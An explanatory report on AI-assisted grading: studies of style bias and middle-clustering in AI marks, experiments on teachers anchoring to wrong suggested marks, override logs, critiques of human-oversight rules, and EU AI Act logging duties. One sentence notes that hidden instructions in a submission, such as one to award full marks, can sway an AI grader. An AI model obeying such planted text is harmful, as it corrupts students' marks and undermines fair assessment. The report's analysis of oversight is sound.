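AI marks depend more on style than human marks do. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each psychology assignment, such as length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. These features, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in the human marks. Both people and models gave higher marks to longer, denser assignments and to those with a richer vocabulary, but only the models gave higher marks for complex sentences.

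A student writing in a second language may understand the psychology well and still write in short, plain sentences. The researchers warn that such a student could lose marks for reasons unrelated to attainment. They inferred this from the features of the writing and did not compare marks by first language.

Corsi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language, which a model can sometimes infer from the text alone. The bias was strongest when the model's inference was correct. Removing names from essays, as the Greek rules require, would not prevent this. Human markers can be biased in similar ways, and it is unclear from these studies whether AI marking reduces or worsens the problem.

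AI detectors, which some teachers consult when grading, have a related weakness. Internet Policy Review cites a study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. Those detectors are old, and current ones may do better.

Text in a submission can also sway a model, for example a hidden instruction to award full marks.

### Do newer models close the gap?

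Newer models may have improved at marking mathematics and other short answers, though the evidence is thin. The weakest results come from models since replaced, such as Mixtral, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5 came close to the human standard. The findings on how rubrics reduce leniency also rest partly on ChatGPT-4 and may not apply to its successors. In the psychology study, the full rubric made Gemini 3 Flash less accurate and did not help the other two models.

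There is little sign that newer models mark essays better. GPT-5.1 Instant compressed the range of marks about as much as GPT-4o did, and its marks were less repeatable. Studies of single models in 2024 and 2025 found that AI marks clustered in the middle of the scale, and marks from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still did in 2026.

*Exposía* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with recent models. It compared ratings by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with human ratings on separate review criteria, such as structure and language, in an academic writing course. Agreement was mostly between 0.83 and 0.96 on a measure that, like kappa, penalises large differences most. The measure may not correct for chance, so these values are not directly comparable with the kappas above. Rating one narrow criterion is also easier than marking a whole essay.

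The essay studies did not test the strongest AI markers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 Instant are fast models, not the most capable in their families, and the models in the psychology study marked each assignment in one pass without seeing marked examples. A more capable model given good local examples might do better. Companies have also released newer models since March 2026, and they sometimes change existing ones without telling users. Corsi and colleagues therefore advise universities to test any marking tool on their own students' work, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

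## Do teachers catch the machine's mistakes?

Teachers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but they often correct a wrong mark only partway. In the most direct experiment so far, more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a suggested mark out of ten that was three points too low or too high, next to a checklist showing which answers were right. The marks they gave were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average. Few experiments have tested this in grading, so some of the best evidence comes from medicine. None of this evidence shows how many errors a lecturer would catch in an ordinary pile of essays.

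### How a suggested mark can mislead

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. A lecturer might miss a factual error because the AI's comments don't mention it, or accept a suggested mark of 58 for an essay that deserves 68.

Anchoring can affect even a lecturer who reads every word. Suppose the lecturer would have given the essay 68 but sees the software's suggested 58 first, decides it is too low and enters 62. The lecturer believes they have overruled the software, and the usage log records an override. But the mark is six points lower than it would have been without the suggestion.

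The same report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Grading software can easily make corrections extra work, since accepting a mark may take one click, while changing it may mean entering new scores for several criteria and rewriting the comments.

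When the marker sees the AI's score probably also matters. A lecturer who sees it first may read the essay looking for reasons to support it, whereas one who has already chosen a mark can compare the two. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 essays on their own, then saw the AI's scores, confidence levels and explanations and could revise their marks.

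People could also anchor on their own first mark. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) tested for this in a randomised trial with reviewers of academic papers and found no sign of it. Some reviewers scored a paper under conditions that made it look weaker, then revised their scores. Their revised scores were about the same as those of a control group that had only seen the paper at its best. This is encouraging for lecturers who mark first and look at the suggestion afterwards, but it is only weak evidence about the influence of someone else's mark.

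### Wrong marks shown to 1,339 Greek teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) deliberately gave teachers wrong suggested marks. Each teacher received one student exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the right mark was 8. For the others, only one was correct, so the right mark was 2.

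The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Anyone who accepted the 5 was three points off.

| Right mark | Suggested mark | Average error, "colleague" label | Average error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 (too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 (too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

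When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, such as age, experience and usual leniency, the researchers estimated the gap between the two labels at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the "colleague" label. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

The 22% compares two labels and is not the share of AI errors that teachers missed. The 1.58 is more important for an advisory rule. It means that teachers removed only about half of a three-point error, even with the right answers in front of them.

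When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. Goulas and colleagues say teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but the average error was close to two points under each. Some of this error may have been deliberate generosity. Teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account when grading, and some may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10.

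These results are worrying because AI tends to mark strong essays too low and weak ones too high. A strong student would depend on a teacher to raise a harsh AI mark, but the Greek teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague when the mark was harsh. If a weak student got a generous mark, the teacher might leave most of the extra marks in place.

### Distrust did not make teachers more careful

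In an interview reported in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou says that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague but still deferred more to its harsh marks. A school therefore can't assume that sceptical teachers will check carefully.

The researchers suggest that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent. They attribute about 73% of the label's effect to the AI's perceived ability and 47% to its perceived responsibility. They calculated each share separately, so the two can add up to more than 100%.

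This explanation is shaky. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The article also reports that, even in the harsh scenario, teachers thought the AI was less able than a human grader. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they deferred to it because they thought it was more able.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that some differences between the groups could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, schools that put their most enthusiastic AI users in charge of checking may be choosing the wrong people.

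*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) gives some reason to think that the source matters less when people have to work with the content. In this experiment, 273 trainee teachers received written feedback on a mathematics learning goal from an expert, a peer or a language model, without knowing which. Their guesses about the author affected how they rated the feedback, but only the feedback's quality was significantly associated with how much of it they used when revising the goal. However, using advice to improve a text is a different task from checking someone else's mark.

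### What the Greek experiment leaves open

Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. But every teacher in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the results don't show how far teachers would have strayed from the right mark without one.

Two other trials, both listed in the AEA RCT Registry, include such a group. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* is an online experiment in which school teachers grade short examples of student work with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a short rationale. It was due to finish in November 2025. *Teacher Biases and AI* has teachers mark a real student script with or without AI and varies the student's name, which should show whether AI reduces or increases any bias linked to names. Neither trial seems to have published results yet.

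The planted errors were also easier to spot than most real ones. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that AI disagreed with an expert most often on answers of middling quality. Teachers can't use a checklist to decide who is right about those answers.

Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could lead teachers either to rely more on AI or to judge more independently. Teachers might also take more care with real students than they did in the experiment, where nobody's grade was at stake and the researchers thanked each teacher with a €0.50 donation to charity.

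### Evidence from medicine

Some medical experiments help fill the gap because they include people who work without AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to pretend to be doctors and diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells. The task was easy unaided, but the AI made systematic errors in one direction.

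In the first of three experiments, the researchers told some of the 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The first wording led fewer students to follow wrong advice. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the third experiment, with 243 participants, people who had both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who had no AI.

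The direction of the AI's errors made no significant difference, unlike in the Greek experiment. So the gap between harsh and lenient marks may be specific to grading, or even to that one exercise.

These experiments also tested whether people keep making the AI's errors after they stop using it, as participants had in an earlier study by Vicente and Matute. Warnings reduced this effect. If something similar happens in grading, a lecturer who spends a term with software that pulls marks towards the middle might start marking that way without it. The university would then have trouble using that lecturer's marks to test the software.

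Radiologists made the opposite mistake in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) by giving the AI's predictions too little weight. Seeing those predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which markers could easily do too. If a lecturer and an AI both give a high mark to a long essay with an impressive vocabulary, the length and vocabulary may have influenced both marks, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the essay's quality than it seems.

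Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to have either a person or the AI decide a case alone than to have a person decide with the AI's help. Under a rule that AI marks are only advisory, a university could not let the AI grade alone, but it could still have lecturers mark the hardest essays without an AI suggestion.

### What override rates can show

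An override rate is the share of AI suggestions that people change or reject. It is easy to calculate if the software keeps the right records, but it doesn't show whether people are catching errors.

The best recent figure comes from an American introductory economics course, where teaching assistants agreed with 88% of an AI tool's rubric judgements, according to the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, FeedbackWriter, which helped 11 assistants comment on 1,366 essays. For each rubric item, it highlighted relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The assistants could accept, edit or dismiss any of this.

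The assistants therefore disagreed with about 12% of the judgements. Without an independent check of the essays, we can't tell how many of those judgements were wrong, or how many of the 88% that the assistants accepted were wrong.

Some logs record little, as a University of Washington pilot with 19 school teachers shows. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers used a platform called Colleague AI in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. In the median case, the AI graded 92.2% of the work.

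The logs counted assignments, submissions and resubmissions, and recorded whether the teacher used the platform to return feedback. They did not count how often teachers edited a comment or changed a mark, so the 92.2% figure does not show how many of the AI's marks became final. Tian and colleagues write that teachers did not treat the AI's output as final, but they base this on surveys, discussions and interviews.

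The teachers gave good reasons for checking. One had set an assessment worth 10 points, and the AI marked some students out of 20. Another found it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. Only 13 of the 19 teachers returned the survey, which also asked about the AI's comments: 57% found them clear and useful, 24% vague or unhelpful, and 18% incorrect or misleading. In interviews, teachers generally trusted the comments more than the scores.

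Students also noticed problems. One teacher's students were confused by very positive comments paired with a low score, and asked whether the grade was accurate. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), apparently about the same pilot, describes teachers stepping in to explain such mismatches. Students' questions are a useful extra check, but students are much more likely to question a mark that seems too low than one that seems too high.

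The teachers had also volunteered, so they may have been more interested in AI than most. They tested the platform for only seven weeks and had weekly discussion sessions. Their habits might differ in the third year of routine use.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examines 41 such policies and concludes that people generally can't do the checking they require. He also argues that because the policies are written as if people can, governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial systems without fixing them.

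Green also argues that these policies let agencies and suppliers avoid blame. Suppose a university buys software that marks the best essays too low, and gives each lecturer a weekend to confirm 150 marks. If a student complains about missing a first, the university can reply that a lecturer confirmed the mark. The lecturer then has to answer for the error, although someone else chose the software and set the deadline. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

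He would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. The EU AI Act's impact assessment requires much less, since a university does not have to prove that its lecturers catch errors.

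Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it means that people can't correct a machine. The Greek teachers removed about half of a harsh error. Green's own article describes how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's wrong risk scores. People seem to correct some of a machine's mistakes, but not reliably, which is a serious problem when a degree depends on the result.

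His claim about legitimacy is harder to answer. Neither the Greek decision nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a school could comply with both without knowing how well its teachers check. Megalokonomou makes the same complaint in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), saying that human oversight tends to be assumed to work "instead of being tested".

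### Do training, time and authority help?

Supporters of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence applies only to bad oversight, and that trained reviewers with enough time and real authority would do better. The economics course is the best test of that claim in marking. The university chose the course's teaching assistants competitively, and they practised applying the same standard and discussed the criteria. The software left the final comment and score boxes empty, so an assistant had to confirm every message before a student saw it.

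Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the 354 students to receive either AI-assisted feedback or feedback that the assistants wrote without AI, and swapped the groups for the second assignment. AI-assisted feedback led to better revisions, by half a standard deviation, which is enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. The assistants also said that the AI helped them find errors they had overlooked in the essays. But scores on a later test of what the students had learned did not differ significantly between the groups.

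This is good evidence that AI can help trained people give feedback, but weaker evidence that they catch the AI's mistakes. Students' revisions improved more when assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive suggestions, so much of the benefit may have come from good suggestions rather than from removing bad ones. No group in the trial received the AI's comments unchecked, so we can't tell how much the checking added. The trial also studied comments on drafts, and assistants might respond differently to a suggested final grade.

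None of these grading studies varied how much time or authority the reviewer had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so it is reasonable to expect trained, unhurried reviewers to catch more mistakes than tired ones. A university can't yet look up the size of that difference and would have to measure it with its own staff.

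### The errors left in 200 scripts

A simple calculation shows how imperfect checking affects a set of grades. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI grades 200 scripts and gets 15% of them wrong. That is 30 wrong grades and 170 correct ones. Reviewers catch and correct 40% of the wrong grades, or 12, leaving 18. They also change 2% of the correct grades to wrong ones, adding an average of 3.4 errors. The average total is 21.4 wrong grades, or 10.7% of the scripts.

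In general, the number of errors left is

$$E = N\,[\,e(1-c) + (1-e)s\,]$$

where $N$ is the number of scripts, $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ is the share of wrong grades that reviewers catch, and $s$ is the share of correct grades that they spoil. The table varies the catch rate and adds a more accurate AI for comparison.

| Share of wrong grades caught | Errors left if the AI gets 15% wrong | Errors left if the AI gets 5% wrong |
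|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 30 | 10 |
| 0% | 33.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 27.4 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| 80% | 9.4 | 5.8 |

With the less accurate AI, reviewing helps if reviewers catch more than about 11% of the wrong grades. At a catch rate of 40%, it removes 8.6 errors, so reviewers read about 23 scripts for each error they remove. That may still be worthwhile if one of those errors would have kept a student from getting their degree.

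With the more accurate AI, reviewers have to catch 38% of the wrong grades to make up for the correct ones they spoil. If they catch 40%, they remove a net 0.2 errors. The spoiling rate matters more as the AI improves, because there are more correct grades to spoil and fewer wrong ones to catch. Reviewers might also catch a smaller share of the errors, since those that remain would probably be subtle.

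The calculation treats every error as either fixed or missed, but a Greek teacher who raised the 5 to a 6.5 when the right mark was 8 only partly fixed the error. The calculation also leaves out the errors lecturers would make when marking without AI. If they would get 10% of these grades wrong, reviewing the less accurate AI's grades and catching 40% of its errors would produce slightly worse results than not using it.

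The same numbers show why a usage log isn't enough to tell whether the checking works. In the original example, reviewers change 15.4 of the 200 grades and accept about 92%. Reviewers who caught no errors and wrongly changed 9% of the correct grades would also accept about 92%, but would leave 45 wrong grades instead of 21.

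## What must a teacher do, and what must be recorded, before a grade counts?

Before a grade counts, a teacher should read the work, judge it against the rubric and deliberately adopt a mark. The school should record what the software suggested, what the teacher entered and, for at least some of the work, why. Few rules are this detailed. Even the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to produce logs, does not require those logs to include the suggested or final mark.

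### What a ban on auto-confirmation excludes

Ofqual (2026) says that using AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. A principle like that doesn't tell a software developer what to build. A ban on auto-confirmation is more practical, because it closes four specific routes from a suggested mark to an official one:

- **Timed release.** The mark becomes official when a deadline passes and nobody has objected.
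- **Automatic return.** The software sends the mark and comments to the student before the teacher has seen them. The gradebook may still be empty, but the student already has a result, and a teacher who disagrees has to take it back.
- **Direct entry.** The software writes the mark into the official gradebook, so the teacher can only correct it afterwards.
- **Whole-class approval.** One click adopts every suggested mark, including those for essays that nobody has opened.

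The ban on whole-class approval is the most contentious rule because a person does act, but the click shows only that the lecturer wanted the marks to go out. *Sztuczna inteligencja w szkole. Tego nauczyciel nie powinien robić automatycznie*, in the Polish legal daily Gazeta Prawna, argues that oversight under the EU AI Act means more than formally clicking "approve".

Some suppliers already advertise a ban on the other three routes. *The rules we grade by*, a standard published by the grading company Treemarks, promises that the software will not release or record any mark until an authorised member of the course staff has checked and approved it. This is the company's description of its own product, so a school would want to test it before buying, for instance by leaving a batch of marks untouched for a week to see whether any are released or recorded.

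### The teacher who removed auto-return

Swanson (2026), an American engineering teacher, built an AI grading tool that could return work automatically, and found a problem with that feature. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* describes how he came back from two days of school trips in 2024 to about 450 ungraded assignments. He would normally have marked them credit or no credit, so students who were practising something wrongly went uncorrected. He built the tool to grade work against his rubric and handouts instead. Its most automated feature, auto-return, could send the student a grade and a comment without any action from him, even for late work.

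Then a student told Swanson that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. It was accurate, but the student wrongly believed that his teacher had made a judgement.

In April 2026 he removed auto-return and the automatic grading of late work. The tool now puts every drafted grade and comment on a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return them. He says that a reviewer must check the work against the rubric and take responsibility for the result, and that glancing at a score and clicking "approve" is not enough.

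This is one teacher's account of his own software, and he doesn't report how long he now spends on each piece or how many mistakes he catches. It is still useful because it separates two arguments for confirmation that people often confuse. The first is that teachers catch errors, though the Greek experiment suggests they catch only some. The second, Swanson's, is that a student who receives a teacher's judgement is entitled to assume that the teacher made it. This argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake.

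He also found that students challenge the AI more readily than they challenge him. The tool sometimes deducted points because a screenshot had cut off the edge of a page, and the students came to him and got their points back. Such challenges mainly help correct marks that are too low.

### Bulk approval and other disputed cases

A lecturer might read 15 of 150 essays, find the suggested marks sound and approve the other 135 together, reasoning that factories and auditors also rely on samples. Some suppliers' advice is ambiguous on whether this is acceptable. The teacher's guide from Colleague AI, the platform in the University of Washington pilot, says that teachers review every score, but also calls it good practice to "double-check a few responses" before sending feedback.

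A sample of 15 is weak evidence, though. If 15 of the 150 marks are wrong, a random sample of 15 will miss all of them about 19% of the time. On average it will include one or two, so a lecturer who corrects every error in the sample will still leave 13 or 14 wrong marks in place. Sampling can help a lecturer decide whether a tool is good enough to use, but it doesn't correct wrong marks on essays outside the sample.

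The case for checking only a sample is stronger for weekly practice work. Swanson's alternative to AI was a tick for completion, and many students would rather have an imperfect comment than none. A school could reasonably allow bulk approval only for work that carries no marks. The ICO's draft guidance already treats essays outside the sample as decided solely by software when their marks have significant effects.

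Other cases are easier to settle if a school treats confirming a mark and publishing it as separate steps. A lecturer who has confirmed 150 marks one by one can publish them all with a single click, because the lecturer has already decided each mark. A grader who scores a group of identical short answers together has also judged the answer, but if the software grouped different answers by mistake, some students have a mark that no person considered.

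Automatic zeros deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because a student who receives a 0 when a deadline passes may have submitted a file that the system failed to read. Treemarks requires a person to check the original submission before recording any zero, because a page that is blank in an exported file may not be blank in the student's work.

Immediate feedback on drafts is a harder case. Colleague AI lets teachers choose whether students see the AI's feedback immediately, which it recommends for practice, or only after the teacher finalises the grade, which it recommends for exams. Neither setting changes an official mark, so immediate feedback on practice work does not break a ban on auto-confirmation. Swanson's objection still applies if students think their teacher wrote the comments.

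Correcting a rubric can also reopen marks that a teacher has already confirmed. Treemarks says that it re-grades everything under the final version if part of a rubric changes during marking, and that one student's successful challenge applies to everyone who gave the same answer. This is fair to students who don't complain, but the new marks are suggestions again, and a strict ban would require someone to confirm each changed mark.

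### How long each workflow takes for 150 essays

Confirmation can take several forms, and they differ greatly in cost. The figures below are for 150 essays of 2,000 words, on invented but reasonable assumptions:

- Marking an essay from scratch, with comments, takes 15 minutes.
- Checking the AI's mark and comments takes 10 minutes. At 250 words a minute, reading the essay once takes eight of them.
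- Two independent marks differ by more than five on 40% of essays, or 60 of the 150. That roughly fits the errors in the psychology study at Cambridge and Nottingham.
- A lecturer who marks first needs one minute to compare each mark with the AI's and five more to reconsider each of those 60 essays.
- A further reader takes 15 minutes per essay.

| Workflow | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| One lecturer, no AI | 37.5 |
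| Lecturer marks first, then sees the AI's mark | 45 |
| AI marks first, then the lecturer checks | 25 |
| Two people mark, and a third reads the disagreements | 90 |
| One person and the AI mark separately, and a second person reads the disagreements | 52.5 |
| AI marks first, with 15 planted errors | 29.3 |
| Lecturer checks 15 essays and approves the rest | 2.5 |

**When the lecturer marks first**, the AI's suggestion can't anchor the lecturer's first mark, and the school gets an independent mark to compare with the AI's. This takes 7.5 hours longer than marking without AI, so a university would choose it to improve its marking. The software has to hide the suggestion until the lecturer enters a mark, because busy lecturers will otherwise look at it first.

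Most products reverse the order and have the AI mark first, which is where the savings come from. This saves the lecturer 12.5 hours compared with working alone, but only if checking is faster than marking. If a careful check takes 15 minutes per essay, the saving disappears. A lecturer who gets through all 150 essays in five hours spends two minutes on each, enough to read about 500 of the 2,000 words.

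**Double marking** is the traditional way to handle disagreement between markers, but it takes 90 hours, so universities ration it. Replacing one marker with an AI reduces the time to 52.5 hours. But the further reader only sees essays on which the two marks differ, so nobody rechecks an essay if the lecturer and the AI make the same mistake on it. The further reader should mark without seeing either mark, since otherwise they may just average the two.

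**Planted errors** test whether the lecturer's checking works. Someone marks 15 of the essays in advance, which takes 3.75 hours, and the software then shows the lecturer a suggested mark that is, say, ten marks off. Setting up and undoing the test takes another half-hour. England's exam boards similarly mix pre-marked answers into an examiner's work, but they test the examiner's own marking rather than how well they check a machine's.

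Fifteen planted errors are too few to judge one lecturer. If the lecturer corrects nine, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 84%. If lecturers across a department correct 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. Departments should use the test to judge their procedure, not to rank staff. Staff should know that the university runs such tests, and the software must stop planted marks from reaching students.

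A mixture may be the best use of the lecturer's time. Suppose the lecturer marks a random 50 essays before seeing the AI's marks, and checks the other 100 the usual way, seeing the AI's marks first. That takes about 32 hours, less than marking without AI, and gives the university 50 independent comparisons each time. Before releasing any marks, the university could then check whether the AI was pulling that year's marks towards the middle.

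Whichever workflow a school uses, some decisions should also pause grading for a teacher's review. Treemarks defines these in advance, including a mark that would change a student's standing, low confidence about how to apply the rubric, a question about course policy, and an answer key that doesn't match the problem. This is sensible but not sufficient, because a model that confidently gives a weak essay 48 will not pause for review.

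### What a useful override reason says

A useful reason gives the criterion, the evidence in the work and the rubric level that applies. "Disagree" or "too harsh" adds nothing to the two marks. "Evidence: discusses two relevant studies on page 3, so 8 out of 20, not 2" lets someone else check the reason against the essay.

A course leader who reads 40 recorded reasons for changing a mark might notice that the software keeps missing evidence in tables. The university could report this pattern to the supplier, without students' details, so that the supplier could fix the fault. A colleague reviewing a complaint would know why the mark changed, and the student could ask to see the explanation.

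If nobody reads the reasons teachers record, teachers will soon notice and start writing "see essay" instead of explaining. A school that already holds moderation meetings can read the reasons there. Gulf News' *How fair is your child's grade?* describes a United Arab Emirates system for 2026–27 in which teachers, principals, directors of school clusters and the education ministry all check marks, and schools compare teachers' results in regular sessions. The policy concerns marking in general, but the same sessions could examine why teachers reject AI suggestions.

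A serious objection to asking for reasons is that it makes accepting a suggestion easier than changing it. The annotation experiment described earlier found that people correct fewer wrong suggestions when a correction takes extra work. Agilix Labs' *BusyBee Reaches 3 Million K-12 Submissions* (2026) reports that teachers using BusyBee, the company's AI grading product for American schools, approve 63% of suggested grades without editing them, up from 48% a year earlier. The company presents this as growing trust, but it could also mean that the suggestions improved or that teachers started checking less.

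At that rate, a lecturer with 150 essays would accept about 95 suggested marks and change 55. If giving a reason takes one minute, the changes add 55 minutes of work that accepting the suggestions would not. A lecturer who is unsure whether an essay deserves 58 or 62 therefore has an incentive to accept a suggested 58.

Schools have at least four ways to correct this imbalance:

| Remedy | Extra time for 150 essays | Main weakness |
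|---|---|---|
| A reason for every mark | 2.5 hours | Lecturers may copy the AI's comments |
| A reason for every change and one in five acceptances | About 75 minutes | Accepting is still easier most of the time |
| A menu of standard reasons for changes | A few minutes | Says little about the essay |
| An empty mark box, with no reasons at all | A few minutes | Leaves no explanation |

Requiring lecturers to give reasons for a sample of the AI marks they accept seems the best compromise, if the software chooses the sample at random and requests the reasons only after the lecturer has confirmed the mark. A lecturer who knew in advance which essays were in the sample would read them more carefully than the rest. But a lecturer asked afterwards can invent a justification for a mark they barely considered, especially with the AI's rationale on the same screen, so the software should hide that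 rationale while the lecturer writes.

The empty box adds almost no work and combines well with any of the other remedies. Typing 58 into an empty box takes as long as typing 62. The FeedbackWriter tool in the economics course used one. None of the marking studies discussed so far compared these remedies, so a school that adopts one is making an educated guess and could plant errors to test whether it helps.

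### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Three articles of the Act deal with logs, and all of them apply to grading systems from 2 December 2027.

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may pose a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, or helping the deployer monitor it in use.

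*Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs its system generates, to the extent that the provider controls them. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's website, places the same duty on the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

The duty covers only logs "under their control". If a university uses a supplier's online platform, the supplier may hold most of the logs. The university would then meet its duty but have almost nothing to show a student who complained, unless its contract gave it access.

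The Act lists in detail what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For grading systems, the Act sets out only the three general purposes of logging. *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

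A school can still use the purposes of logging to argue for what the log should contain. To monitor a marking system for a sudden drop in one class's marks, it needs a record of those marks, so the log should probably include the suggested mark. It's less clear whether the log should include the final mark, because a gradebook may hold it separately. These articles probably don't cover a lecturer's typed reason, since the system doesn't generate it automatically. A rule meant to require written reasons for overrides must therefore state that requirement explicitly.

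Logs alone also don't prove oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for small businesses, says many teams offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. It suggests better evidence, including a named reviewer and a record of what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system went wrong.

Vietnam already has a broader recording duty in force. The draft circular on technology in universities described earlier appears to have become Circular 49, which took effect on 15 August 2026. According to VietnamPlus' *Bộ GD-ĐT ban hành quy định về sử dụng AI*, institutions must store the results of digital assessments so that inspectors can retrieve and verify them. Like the draft, the circular gives AI a supporting role, and it also covers vocational education. The stored result could still be only the final mark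 of 42, without the 36 that the software suggested.

### A worked log entry

This is how an entry might look for the essay in the opening example, where the AI suggested 36 and the lecturer gave 42.

| Field | Entry | Why keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Code 0147, second upload, 1,980 words | Shows which file the AI marked |
| Model version | Supplier's exact version name and settings | Links an error to an update |
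| Prompt and rubric | Prompt 3, rubric 2, both locked on 2 November | Allows someone to repeat the marking |
| Suggested mark | 36, including 2 out of 20 for evidence | Shows what the lecturer saw |
| Order | Suggestion visible before the lecturer chose a mark | Shows whether anchoring was possible |
| Reviewer | Lecturer 12, authorised to change marks | Identifies who is answerable |
| Time | 12 November, opened 10:12, confirmed 10:27 | Shows that confirmation came before release |
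| Final mark | 42, including 8 out of 20 for evidence | Records the decision |
| Reason | "Discusses two relevant studies on page 3. Meets the rubric's level for relevant evidence with little evaluation." | Lets another person check the change |

Comments need a similar record. TeachingEnglish's *Checklist for teachers* advises keeping the AI's draft feedback and the teacher's edited version, along with the prompts, rubrics and outputs. Treemarks attaches a "receipt" to each score, showing the rubric level, the written reason and the names of whoever assigned and approved the score. It creates this receipt at the time of the decision, which makes it much more useful than a log that a lecturer fills in from memory after a complaint.

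Some universities require far less. The University of Utah's *Guidelines for Responsible Use of AI in Grading* requires an instructor or designated grader to review AI-assisted output before finalising grades. It calls only for brief notes on the tool, how the instructor used and validated it, and its known limitations. One page of notes could cover a whole course. Such notes are enough to show that the instructor took reasonable care in choosing the tool, but not to explain how one student's mark changed from 36 to 42.

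A log should also be hard to alter without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log someone could secretly change has no value as evidence. The article's writer has an interest in this conclusion, because they are developing a product that signs logs cryptographically. "No value" is also too strong for a university that has emails and a marked script as well. As a simple precaution, the system could add each correction as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

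### Retention, privacy and student access

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many courses. If a lecturer marks an essay in November, a university that keeps logs for the minimum period could delete the entry in May, before a June exam board settles the course result. The Act also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, which should lead universities to keep entries at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

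Keeping every record for ever is also a problem, because essays can contain intimate details and the log ties them to a judgement. TeachingEnglish tells teachers to keep prompts and outputs, but also to delete learners' work from AI systems after use unless school policy requires otherwise. A prompt normally contains the essay, so a teacher can't fully follow both instructions with the same file.

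Storing the records separately can help protect students' privacy. The school keeps the essay in its own records, the AI tool receives a copy under a code and deletes it after marking, and the log holds the code, the marks and the reason given. Utah requires staff to remove direct and indirect identifiers from student work before any AI system processes it, even one the university has approved. The school still needs a key that connects each code to a student, and few people should have access to it. After the appeal period, the school could delete the individual log entries and keep only totals, such as how often lecturers raised a failing mark suggested by the AI.

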